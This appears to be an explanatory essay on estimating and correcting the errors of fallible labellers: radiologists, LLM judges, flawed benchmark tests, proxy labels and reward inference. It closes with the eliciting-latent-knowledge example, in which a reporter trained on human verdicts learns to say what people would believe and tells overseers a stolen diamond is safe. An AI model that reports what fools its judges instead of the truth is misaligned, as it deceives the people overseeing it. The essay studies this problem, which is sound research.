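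One correct measurement would show which of the two possible truths is right, since they have opposite signs on every scan. Real problems have more than two possible truths, but Li and Cai show that choosing weights for m teachers requires estimating at most m − 1 unknown quantities, however many features the student has. Knowing how the teachers were trained can reduce that number. For instance, if each teacher is the best fit to the truth from a known set of features, its answers determine part of f.

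### What contradictions prove

If every scan has one correct label, a radiologist who reads a scan twice and changes the label must have been wrong at least once. Four radiologists each read 65 lung scans twice, and the most consistent of them changed 11 labels. At least 11 of that radiologist's 130 labels were therefore wrong, or 8.5 per cent. The true error rate may be much higher, because this method misses any mistake the radiologist made both times.

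Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the same reasoning to find errors that two language models share. They ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if both models accept both claims, they share an error, and nobody has to know which claim is false to detect it. In one illustration, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The check detects those six shared errors but misses the other four, in which the models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

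In tests on 15 models, the check proved between 30 and 78 per cent of the shared errors in the models' written answers, after their general tendency to say yes was removed. It is least useful for models that have learned to answer opposite claims consistently, because they rarely contradict themselves even when they are wrong.

### Estimating error rates from agreement

With stronger assumptions, we can estimate each oracle's error rate instead of only setting a lower limit on it. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for estimating observers' error rates from patient records that have no answer key. It assumes that among cases of the same true class, one observer's mistakes are independent of another's.

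A simple case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose each oracle has the same accuracy on malignant and benign nodules, and let c be twice that accuracy minus 1, so that c is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. Two oracles agree when both are right or both are wrong, and if their errors are independent, a little algebra gives

2 × (agreement rate of A and B) − 1 = c_A × c_B

Three oracles give three such equations for three unknowns. Suppose A agrees with B on 58 per cent of nodules and with C on 58 per cent, while B and C agree on 52 per cent. The three products are then 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, so c_A² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64. So c_A is 0.8 and A's accuracy is 90 per cent. The same method gives B and C an accuracy of 60 per cent each. The same agreement rates would arise if A were right 10 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent, so the hospital must also assume that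 most of its oracles do better than chance.

Dawid and Skene's full method allows each oracle a different error rate for each class. It begins with a guess at every nodule's true class, usually the majority vote. Treating these guesses as correct, it estimates how common each class is and how often each oracle gives each label to nodules of each class. It then uses these estimates and Bayes' rule to compute the probability that each nodule is malignant. Those probabilities replace the guesses, and the two steps repeat until the estimates barely change. Toloka, a crowd-labelling company, describes the same two steps in its software documentation.

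Suppose half of all nodules are malignant, A calls one malignant, and B and C call it benign. With the accuracies above, A's label multiplies the odds of malignancy by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each of the other labels multiplies them by 0.4/0.6. The final odds are 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent, so the method labels the nodule malignant, against the majority.

The repeated steps, called the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, can settle on a poor answer if the starting point is bad. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) computes a starting point from statistics of the labels and proves that the resulting estimates are close to the best possible. A better starting point does not help if the independence assumption is false.

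Suppose B and C are copies of one program, still right 60 per cent of the time. They now agree on every nodule, and each agrees with A on 58 per cent of them. Because the copies always agree, the equations give them both an accuracy of 100 per cent and A an accuracy of 58 per cent, even though A is the more accurate oracle.

Errors can also coincide without any copying, because some cases are harder for everyone. If one scan in ten is faint, and three radiologists each err on 5 per cent of clear scans and 70 per cent of faint ones, each has an overall error rate of 11.5 per cent. If their errors are independent within each type of scan, any two of them agree on 87.25 per cent of all scans. Under the assumption that errors are independent across all scans, that agreement implies an error rate of only 6.8 per cent. The estimate is too low because agreement reduces it even when the radiologists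 are wrong about the same faint scan.

### How independent are language-model judges?

Developers now often use language models to judge other models' answers, and some combine several judges in the hope that their errors will cancel. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) notes that weighting each judge's vote by its accuracy is the best rule if the judges' errors are independent given the truth. It also proves that this rule can fall short of the best one if the errors have common causes, such as shared training text.

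Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independence is left. Nine judges from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, their average is about as reliable as the average of this many independent judges:

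k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of pairs, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single judge. In a simulation that kept each judge's error pattern but made the judges' errors independent of one another, the vote was right about 94 per cent of the time. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1 per cent of them, compared with about 0.02 per cent if their errors had been independent. Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7 per cent, lower than the majority vote, though it did slightly better than the vote on another of the four datasets.

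Some of these errors may be defensible answers, since Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80 per cent of people gave the same answer, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Other studies find the same pattern in different tasks. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer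 87 per cent of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, lower than the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong at once, but the paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

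A common precaution is to have one developer's model check another's. Gorbett and colleagues give a formula that shows how much this can achieve. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, they both accept a false claim at the rate

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 10 per cent of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 1 per cent of those claims. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read models' internal activations, and found an average error correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. In this example, those correlations would raise the rate of shared errors to 4.2 and 3.3 per cent. In their data, pairing models from different families reduced the rate only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another kind of classifier the rate rose slightly. Making both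 models more accurate would reduce shared errors more, because lower error rates shrink both terms of the formula.

Agreement among a panel's members is weak evidence that the panel is right. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that a common measure of a panel's uncertainty, based on how its votes split, is zero for every unanimous verdict, even a wrong one.

### Estimating error rates from one oracle

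A hospital with only one radiologist cannot compare her labels with a colleague's, but it may be able to estimate her error rates from scans whose true class is almost certain. If every nodule with a particular appearance is malignant, the share she labels malignant is 1 minus her miss rate. If every one is benign, that share is her false-alarm rate. A developer can therefore train a model to predict her labels and estimate both rates from the highest and lowest probabilities it gives for "malignant". If these are 0.8 and 0.1, she misses 20 per cent of cancers and raises false alarms on 10 per cent of benign nodules.

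This requires accurate probabilities, which a network that has memorised its labels will not give. It also requires some nodules that are almost certainly malignant and some that are almost certainly benign. If even the most suspicious nodules are malignant only 90 per cent of the time, the highest probability will be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73, and the hospital will conclude that she misses 27 per cent of cancers instead of 20 per cent. The least realistic requirement is that she errs as often on obvious cases as on difficult ones. The faint-scan radiologist errs on 5 per cent of clear scans, so a hospital that relied on clear scans would put her overall error rate at 5 per cent.

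The lowest rate at which any model disagrees with the oracle's labels is another estimate of the oracle's error rate, provided that the errors are random and equally frequent everywhere and the hypothesis class contains the target function. Angluin and Laird's search for an upper limit on the error rate, as Diochnos presents it, begins with a check that requires about 600 labels for a class of a million functions and a 5 per cent chance of failure. If some function in the class disagrees with fewer than 12.5 per cent of those labels, the hospital can take 25 per cent as a safe upper limit.

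This estimate is too high if even the best available model makes mistakes of its own, and too low if a model can learn the radiologist's systematic errors. A large network may have memorised its training labels, so the hospital would also have to measure the rate on labels the network wasn't trained on.

For the faint-scan radiologist, whose true error rate is 11.5 per cent, every one of these methods gives a figure that is too low:

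| Method | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|
| Labels on near-certain scans | 5% |
| Agreement among three similar radiologists | 6.8% |
| Lowest disagreement rate, using the fine model | 7.5% |

Each method assumes that errors are spread evenly over the scans, but her errors are concentrated on the faint ones. The coarse model's lowest disagreement rate would give the right figure, but only because that model happens to be perfect.

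### Correcting many labels with a few

Gold labels let the hospital measure the oracle's errors directly. Prediction-powered inference combines a small gold sample with a large set of fallible labels. The large set gives a precise but biased estimate, and the gold sample measures the bias. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that each extra fallible label then makes the estimate more precise without biasing it.

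Suppose the hospital wants to know what share of its nodules are malignant. The radiologist has labelled 10,000 of them and called 35 per cent malignant. The hospital also has her labels and biopsy results for another 400, chosen at random. Among these she called 27 benign nodules malignant and 7 malignant nodules benign. Her labels therefore overstate the share by (27 − 7)/400, or 5 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 30 per cent.

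*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of this estimate. One part comes from the large set and the other from the gold sample, where her error rate was 34/400, or 8.5 per cent:

0.35 × 0.65 / 10,000 + (0.085 − 0.05²) / 400 ≈ 0.00023

The standard error is the square root of this, about 1.5 percentage points, so a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 27 to 33 per cent. Her labels alone would give an interval from 34 to 36 per cent, which is narrow but centred too high. The 400 biopsies alone would give an interval about 9 points wide instead of 6. Without her labels, the hospital would need roughly 900 biopsies for the same precision.

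The same method can estimate a model's true risk. The fine model disagrees with the radiologist on 7.5 per cent of scans, and in a random gold sample its true error rate would on average be 2.5 points higher than its disagreement rate. Adding this difference gives an estimate that averages 10 per cent, the true rate. In this case, however, using her labels makes the estimate less precise. With 400 gold labels, its standard error is at least 1.7 points, compared with 1.5 points for counting the model's errors on the gold scans alone. The correction varies because of the scans she mislabels, which make up 11.5 per cent of all scans, more than the 10 per cent the model gets wrong.

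Fallible labels are therefore most useful for checking models that are clearly worse than the oracle. Kohli cites a related theorem by Dorner and colleagues (2025), which shows that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of gold labels needed by more than half.

The correction also depends on how the hospital chose the gold sample. Doctors order biopsies for nodules that look suspicious, so a gold sample of biopsied patients may include many of the radiologist's false alarms and few of the cancers she missed. The gold labels must be free of the errors that the hospital wants to measure. If a committee of radiologists supplied them, any mistake that the committee shared with her would not appear in the comparison. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) proposes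 a way to estimate how far a reference set shares the judges' errors. The method assumes that a single common factor causes the shared errors, but every real panel in the paper failed a preliminary test of that assumption.

If the hospital has no gold sample of its own, limits from earlier studies can still help. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, consider a panel of language models whose errors may depend on one another in any way. Without outside information, the panel's votes are compatible with any share of positive cases from 0 to 100 per cent, even if one assumes that positive cases attract at least as many positive votes as negative cases do.

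Knowing the oracle's minimum accuracy narrows the range of possible true shares. Suppose earlier studies show that the radiologist catches at least 80 per cent of cancers and correctly clears at least 90 per cent of benign nodules. If she labels 35 per cent of nodules malignant, the true share can be at most 35/0.8, or 44 per cent, because more cancers would have produced more malignant labels. It must be at least (35 − 10)/0.9, or 28 per cent, because with fewer cancers, false alarms on at most 10 per cent of benign nodules could not bring the malignant labels up to 35 per cent. The range is wide, but it requires no assumption about which nodules she gets wrong.

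Estimating the amount of error is easier than finding individual wrong labels. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find shared errors among the claims that two models both accepted. On the kinds of claim it was trained on, the detector ranked a shared error above a correctly accepted claim 82 per cent of the time. On new datasets this fell to between 64 and 66 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

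### When the test labels are wrong

Most developers judge models by their accuracy on a test set and treat its labels as correct. If a two-class test has wrong labels at a rate t, independently of the models' errors, a model with a true accuracy of a has a measured accuracy of

a(1 − t) + (1 − a)t

This is the earlier equation for the disagreement rate under random errors, restated in terms of accuracy. The wrong labels again shrink the differences in measured accuracy between models but keep their ranking, as long as t is below one half and the test is large enough.

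The ranking can reverse if a model has learned the errors in the test labels. On new scans labelled by the faint-scan radiologist, the fine model scores 92.5 per cent and a perfect model 88.5 per cent. A model can score above 100 per cent minus the oracle's error rate only by matching some of the wrong labels. A hospital that knew the radiologist's error rate was 11.5 per cent could infer from a score of 92.5 per cent that the model repeated her mistake on at least 4 per cent of scans.

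Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) made an early systematic count of such errors in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio, then asked crowd workers to check them. The workers confirmed that about half of the flagged labels were wrong. From this, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong on average, and at least 6 per cent in ImageNet's validation set. They also found that if mislabelled images were only slightly more common in ImageNet, a small network would outperform a larger one on the corrected labels, apparently because the larger network had learned more of the labelling errors.

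When a model supplies the test labels, its errors also favour some models over others. Kim and colleagues graded models against the answers of another model, the judge. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a wrong answer counted as correct if the judge had made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, which lost credit for correct answers to questions the judge had got wrong. No model could outscore the judge, whose own answers were the answer key.

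In benchmarks of programming ability, the oracle is usually a suite of software tests. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source projects, and a model solves a problem if its change to the code passes every test. Three experts had reviewed each problem before it was included. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the 138. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required implementation details that the description did not specify, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention.

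That comes to about 82 flawed problems, or 16 per cent of the collection. If no model could solve them without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84 per cent, and the best published score was already 80.9 per cent. The true share could be higher, because the audit covered only problems that a model often failed and so would tend to miss tests that accept wrong solutions.

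OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix or details of the description for some problems, so those problems must have been in the training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. While working on one of them, it recalled the name of a parameter from a project's release notes. The tests required that name, but the description didn't mention it. Like the fine model in the scan example, a model with this knowledge can outscore a better programmer.

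OpenAI recommended a newer collection, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, classed 200 of them as broken, or 27.4 per cent of the collection. Engineers who reviewed the same tasks counted 249, or 34.1 per cent. The two reviews differed most over tests that let incomplete solutions pass, which the engineers found more than twice as often.

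Flaws of that kind inflate scores, while overly strict tests lower them, so the share of broken tasks does not show whether a model's score is too high or too low. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the collection because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

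A grader can also make more mistakes on one model than on another even if neither has seen the answers. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined a public ranking of AI agents that change flight bookings for simulated customers. A general-purpose agent trailed one built for the test by 13 percentage points on tasks that involved the booking database. The grader ran only if a conversation formally ended, and the general-purpose agent often closed its conversations in a way that did not trigger the grader. Only 51 per cent of its conversations were graded, compared with 98 per cent of the other agent's, and the ranking counted ungraded conversations as failures.

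When Liu graded the missing conversations by the same rules, the general agent's accuracy rose from 30 to 43 per cent, which tied it with the other agent. The regrading reversed 48 of the 351 pairwise orderings among the 27 recorded runs of the two agents with various models. Most of the gain came from tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing, because the correct outcome was to leave the database unchanged. On tasks that required a change, accuracy rose only from 28 to 33 per cent, but every newly passed attempt contained the required change. The ranking's maintainers confirmed the problem within five weeks and added a warning, but did not change the published scores.

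## Is there always a true function behind the labels?

A biopsy can show whether a radiologist labelled a nodule correctly. It is less clear how to check the label "toxic" on an online remark, or a judgement about what a person really wants. In such cases, there may be no target function apart from the labellers' judgements.

### When a later fact settles the matter

The case for a true function separate from the labels is strongest when the labels concern a fact that no opinion can change. In the study by Takayasu and colleagues, all ten emergency physicians missed the same three cancers, but the patients still had cancer. There can also be a true answer when experts disagree. Sifar and Srivastava (2021), in *Imprecise oracles impose limits to predictability in supervised learning*, cite studies in which radiologists looked for pneumonia on chest X-rays and agreed with a kappa of about 0.4.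 If each radiologist calls half the X-rays positive, two of them disagree on about 30 per cent, but each patient still either has pneumonia or does not.

A biopsy result is also a label, and the pathologist who supplies it can be wrong. But whether the tumour spreads does not depend on what the pathologist writes, so later events can expose the mistake. It can be harder to decide which fact matters. A biopsy shows whether the cells are malignant, but the patient may want to know whether the tumour will ever harm her, and some cancers grow too slowly to do so.

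### When the label measures something else

Accurate labels can do serious damage if they record the wrong fact. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial program that US health systems use to select patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The program takes a year of insurance claims, but not the patient's race, and predicts the patient's total medical spending in the following year as a proxy for illness. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered the others above the 55th.

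The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their later spending and health. Black and White patients with the same score had similar later spending. At the median score, it averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, spending was $1,801 a year lower for Black patients. Possible reasons include difficulty getting to a clinic, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

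In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

More accurate spending records would not have helped. Suppose two patients are equally ill but one receives less treatment. Perfect records show lower spending for that patient, and a model that predicts the records perfectly ranks them as healthier. Testing the model on new spending records would not reveal the problem.

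Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models on the same kind of inputs with different labels. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients to whom each model gave the highest scores:

| Label | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Spending on emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
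| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of label affected the racial make-up of the group far more than it affected the models' accuracy in identifying costly or ill patients. The program's manufacturer found the same bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores, and a new label that combined health with spending reduced this excess by 84 per cent.

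Spending was still a defensible choice. Insurers record it well, the care programme exists partly to reduce costs, and an industry evaluation of the ten most widely used prediction programs judged them by how well they predicted spending. Chronic conditions are a proxy too, because a condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. Blood pressure readings and blood tests, which depend less on a doctor's judgement, also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

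Ultimately, the hospital wants to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care. A patient's benefit is the difference between their health with the programme and without it. No record contains both outcomes for the same patient, although a randomised trial could estimate the average difference for a group. So a target function can exist even when nobody can supply a single correct label for it.

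### When informed people disagree

No later event will settle whether a remark is toxic, and people who have read it carefully may still disagree. Sifar and Srivastava treat such variation as noise in the labels, which limits how well any model can predict them. To measure it, they asked 58 students to choose between safe payments and gambles with the same average payoff, such as 20 tokens for certain or a 20 per cent chance of 100. Each student answered 30 problems, then saw half of them again in the second week and the other half in the third.

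The typical student's two sets of answers agreed with a kappa of 0.25. A standard model of choice had reached 0.43 and 0.51 on two earlier datasets, so it seemed to predict people better than their own previous answers did. But on the new data the model scored only 0.23. Sifar and Srivastava suspect that its developers had fitted it too closely to the earlier data.

These results are the best evidence for treating inconsistency as error, because the students contradicted themselves on identical problems, and differences between people's values can't explain that. But a model can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. Someone who takes a gamble with probability 0.8 gives the same answer twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, while a model that always predicts "gamble" is right 80 per cent of the time. The upper limit on accuracy is the frequency of the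 most common answer, and reaching it shows only that the model can predict the answers.

Aroyo and Welty (2015) argue in *Truth Is a Lie* that disagreement among labelers is information. They asked crowd workers which relation a sentence expressed between two medical terms. The workers all agreed about a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. They disagreed about one that said that, with antibiotics in short supply, people used DDT to control the insects that carry typhus. This disagreement shows that the second sentence is vague.

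Stricter instructions can remove disagreement between annotators without making the labels better. One set of guidelines told annotators to treat geographic relations as permanent, so they had to label a sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from the capital as locating her there. Aroyo and Welty prefer to give simple instructions, have about 15 workers label each sentence, and record all their answers.

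They also claim that truth outside mathematics is relative and that consensus comes closest to it, but this is hard to accept for a cancer that ten physicians missed. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, is more moderate. She accepts majority votes for questions such as whether an image contains a bird, but thinks several answers may be plausible when people judge toxicity. She uses "error" only for slips such as lapses of attention. In a review of research on data labelling from 2020 to 2025, Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) also object to treating disagreement as technical noise.

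An experiment in *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) suggests that each side is partly right. Four annotators judged whether the first sentence in each of 500 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label and gave a reason for each. At least a month later, they reviewed all the labels and reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. Counting each label once per pair, they had chosen 878 labels. For 129 of these, or 15 per cent, nobody who had chosen the label still accepted their own reason for it. That left an average of 1.5 labels per pair. The researchers took the pairs from a collection that people were known to disagree about, so pairs with several valid labels are probably less common in ordinary data.

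If disagreement is legitimate, the target can be the full distribution of answers. If 70 per cent of readers find a remark toxic, a model trained with squared error or cross-entropy will learn to output 0.7. Averaging gave the wrong diameter for the nodule that the radiologist sometimes overlooked, but here the average is correct, because it is the share of readers who find the remark toxic. A website still has to decide whether to remove the remark, and a majority vote could overrule the people the remark insults.

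*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest in which teams predicted both the spread of annotators' answers and each annotator's labels. The winning system showed a language model examples of each annotator's earlier answers, which helped a great deal, while demographic details added almost nothing. On a set of possibly ironic replies in nine languages, it got 28.9 per cent of individual labels wrong, compared with 31.6 per cent for always giving the most common label. The gain is small, and the test included only annotators whose earlier answers the systems had seen, but the result shows that some of the disagreement follows a pattern.

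A predictable disagreement can still be a mistake, as when a radiologist always overrates nodules in young non-smokers. Someone has to judge whether a pattern is an error or a point of view, and the labels do not contain that judgement.

### Values behind imperfect behaviour

The same difficulty arises when a program tries to learn what people want by observing what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning methods use a person's behaviour to infer a reward function, which scores each action in each situation. The behaviour supplies the labels, and the person's values are the target.

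Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, isolates the difficulty in what he calls the "easy goal inference problem". We are given a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, with unlimited computing power to analyse it, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers this problem wide open, even though neither data nor computation is limited.

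With such a table, a program could copy the person perfectly, mistakes included. To do better than the person, it needs a model of which actions are mistakes. The usual test of a model, how accurately it predicts behaviour, doesn't help here because perfect prediction leads only to a perfect copy. Christiano allows an exception for narrow tasks such as driving between two places, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of their errors is good enough. He doubts that such a model would work for designing a city or running a company.

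Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give a formal version of the problem. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour π, so that p(R) = π. Suppose a driver on her way home takes a wrong turning. At least four pairs of planner and reward function explain what she did:

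| Planner | Reward function | Account of the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect planner p | R, which rewards getting home | She wants to get home and made a mistake |
| Ignores rewards and always produces π | Zero for everything | She wants nothing and acts from habit |
| Always picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 otherwise | She wanted to take that turning |
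| −p, which treats every reward as its opposite | −R | She wants to stay away from home and plans backwards |

The last pair works because (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. All four pairs predict the same action in every situation, so further observation cannot distinguish them. Every possible reward function fits the behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. The choice of reward function matters because, whatever a machine does, its shortfall is at least half the worst possible under some reward function compatible with the behaviour.

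When explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Every pair must generate the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The second and third pairs need only a few more instructions than the behaviour does. The fourth adds little more than two minus signs to the first, so simplicity cannot distinguish a set of values from its opposite.

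The realistic explanation is probably longer than the second and third explanations, because it has to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for wine and for chocolate. Mindermann and Armstrong argue for this last step without proving it, and their comparisons assume a programming language that can express the simple steps briefly. They conclude that a program needs "normative assumptions" about values and rationality that it cannot get from observation.

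They also suggest a possible reply. People constantly judge one another's mistakes and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions. If a few shared assumptions are enough, a program could perhaps learn the rest from data.

Another reply is that a model of human error may not have to be exactly right. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, showed that in the worst case, an arbitrarily small error in the model leads to a very large error in the inferred reward. But in the example they construct, the person is biased at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

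Let θ* be the numbers that define the true reward function and θ̂ the program's estimate of them. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, Hong and colleagues prove that

E‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[KL]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's actual choices and those the model predicts for the true reward, averaged over the situations the person faces. The constant c is the smallest rate at which an action's log-probability curves downwards as θ changes. Roughly, the condition rules out someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla but switches to vanilla when chocolate becomes more rewarding. The limit on the squared error is proportional to the divergence, so halving the limit on the distance requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

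They also tested the idea on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a computer game about landing a spacecraft. The program had to infer where the landing pad was from how they flew. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, which misleads a program that assumes nearly perfect play. The estimate of the pad's position improved as the program's model of the players came closer to their real behaviour. There was no sign that a small error in the model caused a large error in the estimate.

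This result is compatible with Mindermann and Armstrong's because the divergence in the bound compares the model's predictions with the person's behaviour under her true reward. A model of the driver as a backwards planner predicts all her actions if it is paired with the opposite of her values, but its predictions are badly wrong when it is paired with her true values. The bound helps a developer whose account of human error is already roughly right, and behaviour alone can't show whether it is. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data would single out one reward function if the model were correct. Their bound covers the error in the inferred reward, but the harm from acting on that reward can be much larger in an unfavourable environment.

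### What the oracle would say with more time

One way to supply the missing standard is to define the correct label as the one the oracle would give with more time and information. For the nodule, that information would include the biopsy, so the correct label would match the biopsy result. The driver would call her turning a mistake as soon as she saw a map, which rules out the theory that she was planning backwards. This definition is attractive because it lets an oracle be wrong by its own standards, even where no outside fact exists.

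It is also partly testable. The annotators in the VariErr experiment had at least a month between rounds and could read one another's reasons. Agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale similar to kappa, when the researchers removed each label whose annotator no longer accepted the reason they had given for it. When the researchers instead kept only labels whose reasons at least two of the other three annotators accepted, agreement reached 0.69, though this filter raises agreement partly by design. The pairs still had an average of 1.28 labels after this filter. More discussion might have reduced that further, but not necessarily to 1.

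The definition picks out a single target only if the oracle's answer eventually settles and the final label doesn't depend on the order in which the information arrives. Mindermann and Armstrong cite evidence against the second requirement. People's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions. When Slovic and Tversky (1974) argued with participants about which choice was rational, some changed their minds. If different arguments would lead the same person to different stable answers, the definition gives several targets and no way to choose between them.

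Philosophers have proposed more careful versions, such as Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts general principles and particular judgements until they fit together. Mindermann and Armstrong consider all such proposals underdefined and disputed, and Christiano doubts that the question of what a "perfect" human would do has a good answer.

The definition also leaves open whose answers count. A hospital can usually ignore this question for nodules, because competent radiologists who have the biopsy result will nearly always agree. But readers may remain divided over whether a remark is toxic, however long they think about it. Somebody then has to choose between the majority's standard, the standard of the people the remark is about, and a separate answer for each reader. Hong and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own field, reward learning, which does not specify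 whose reward to learn or how to combine different people's values.

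## What changes when people judge the outputs of AI systems?

So far, the oracle has mostly labelled things that exist independently of the model, such as scans and photographs. AI developers also ask people to judge a model's own answers, then train on those verdicts. Even if every verdict is correct, the model can match them by learning either what is true or what a person would say. And if training uses the verdicts to change the model's answers, the judge will see more of the kind of answer that fools her.

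### Truth and what a person would say

Suppose a radiologist labels only clear scans and gets them all right. Her labels fit both a function that answers "malignant" when the nodule is malignant and one that answers "malignant" when she would say it is. More clear scans can't distinguish the two functions, because they give the same answer on all of them. If the hospital then uses a model trained on her labels on faint scans, where she is wrong 70 per cent of the time, the two functions give different answers on 70 per cent of those scans.

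*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines this problem for systems that have information their judges lack. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system's predictor takes camera footage and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a fake. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must represent the theft somewhere in its calculations, even though a person watching the footage would see nothing wrong.

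The developers therefore add a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on situations simple enough for people to answer with confidence. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator finds the answer in the predictor's calculations and puts it into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer. The two reporters give the same answer to every training question that people answer correctly. But if a thief fools the camera, the translator reports the theft, while the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

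The simulator and the translator match correct labels equally well, but human errors can favour the simulator. If people mislabel a certain kind of footage in the same way every time, the simulator matches their labels and the translator does not. Random errors favour neither, since neither can predict them.

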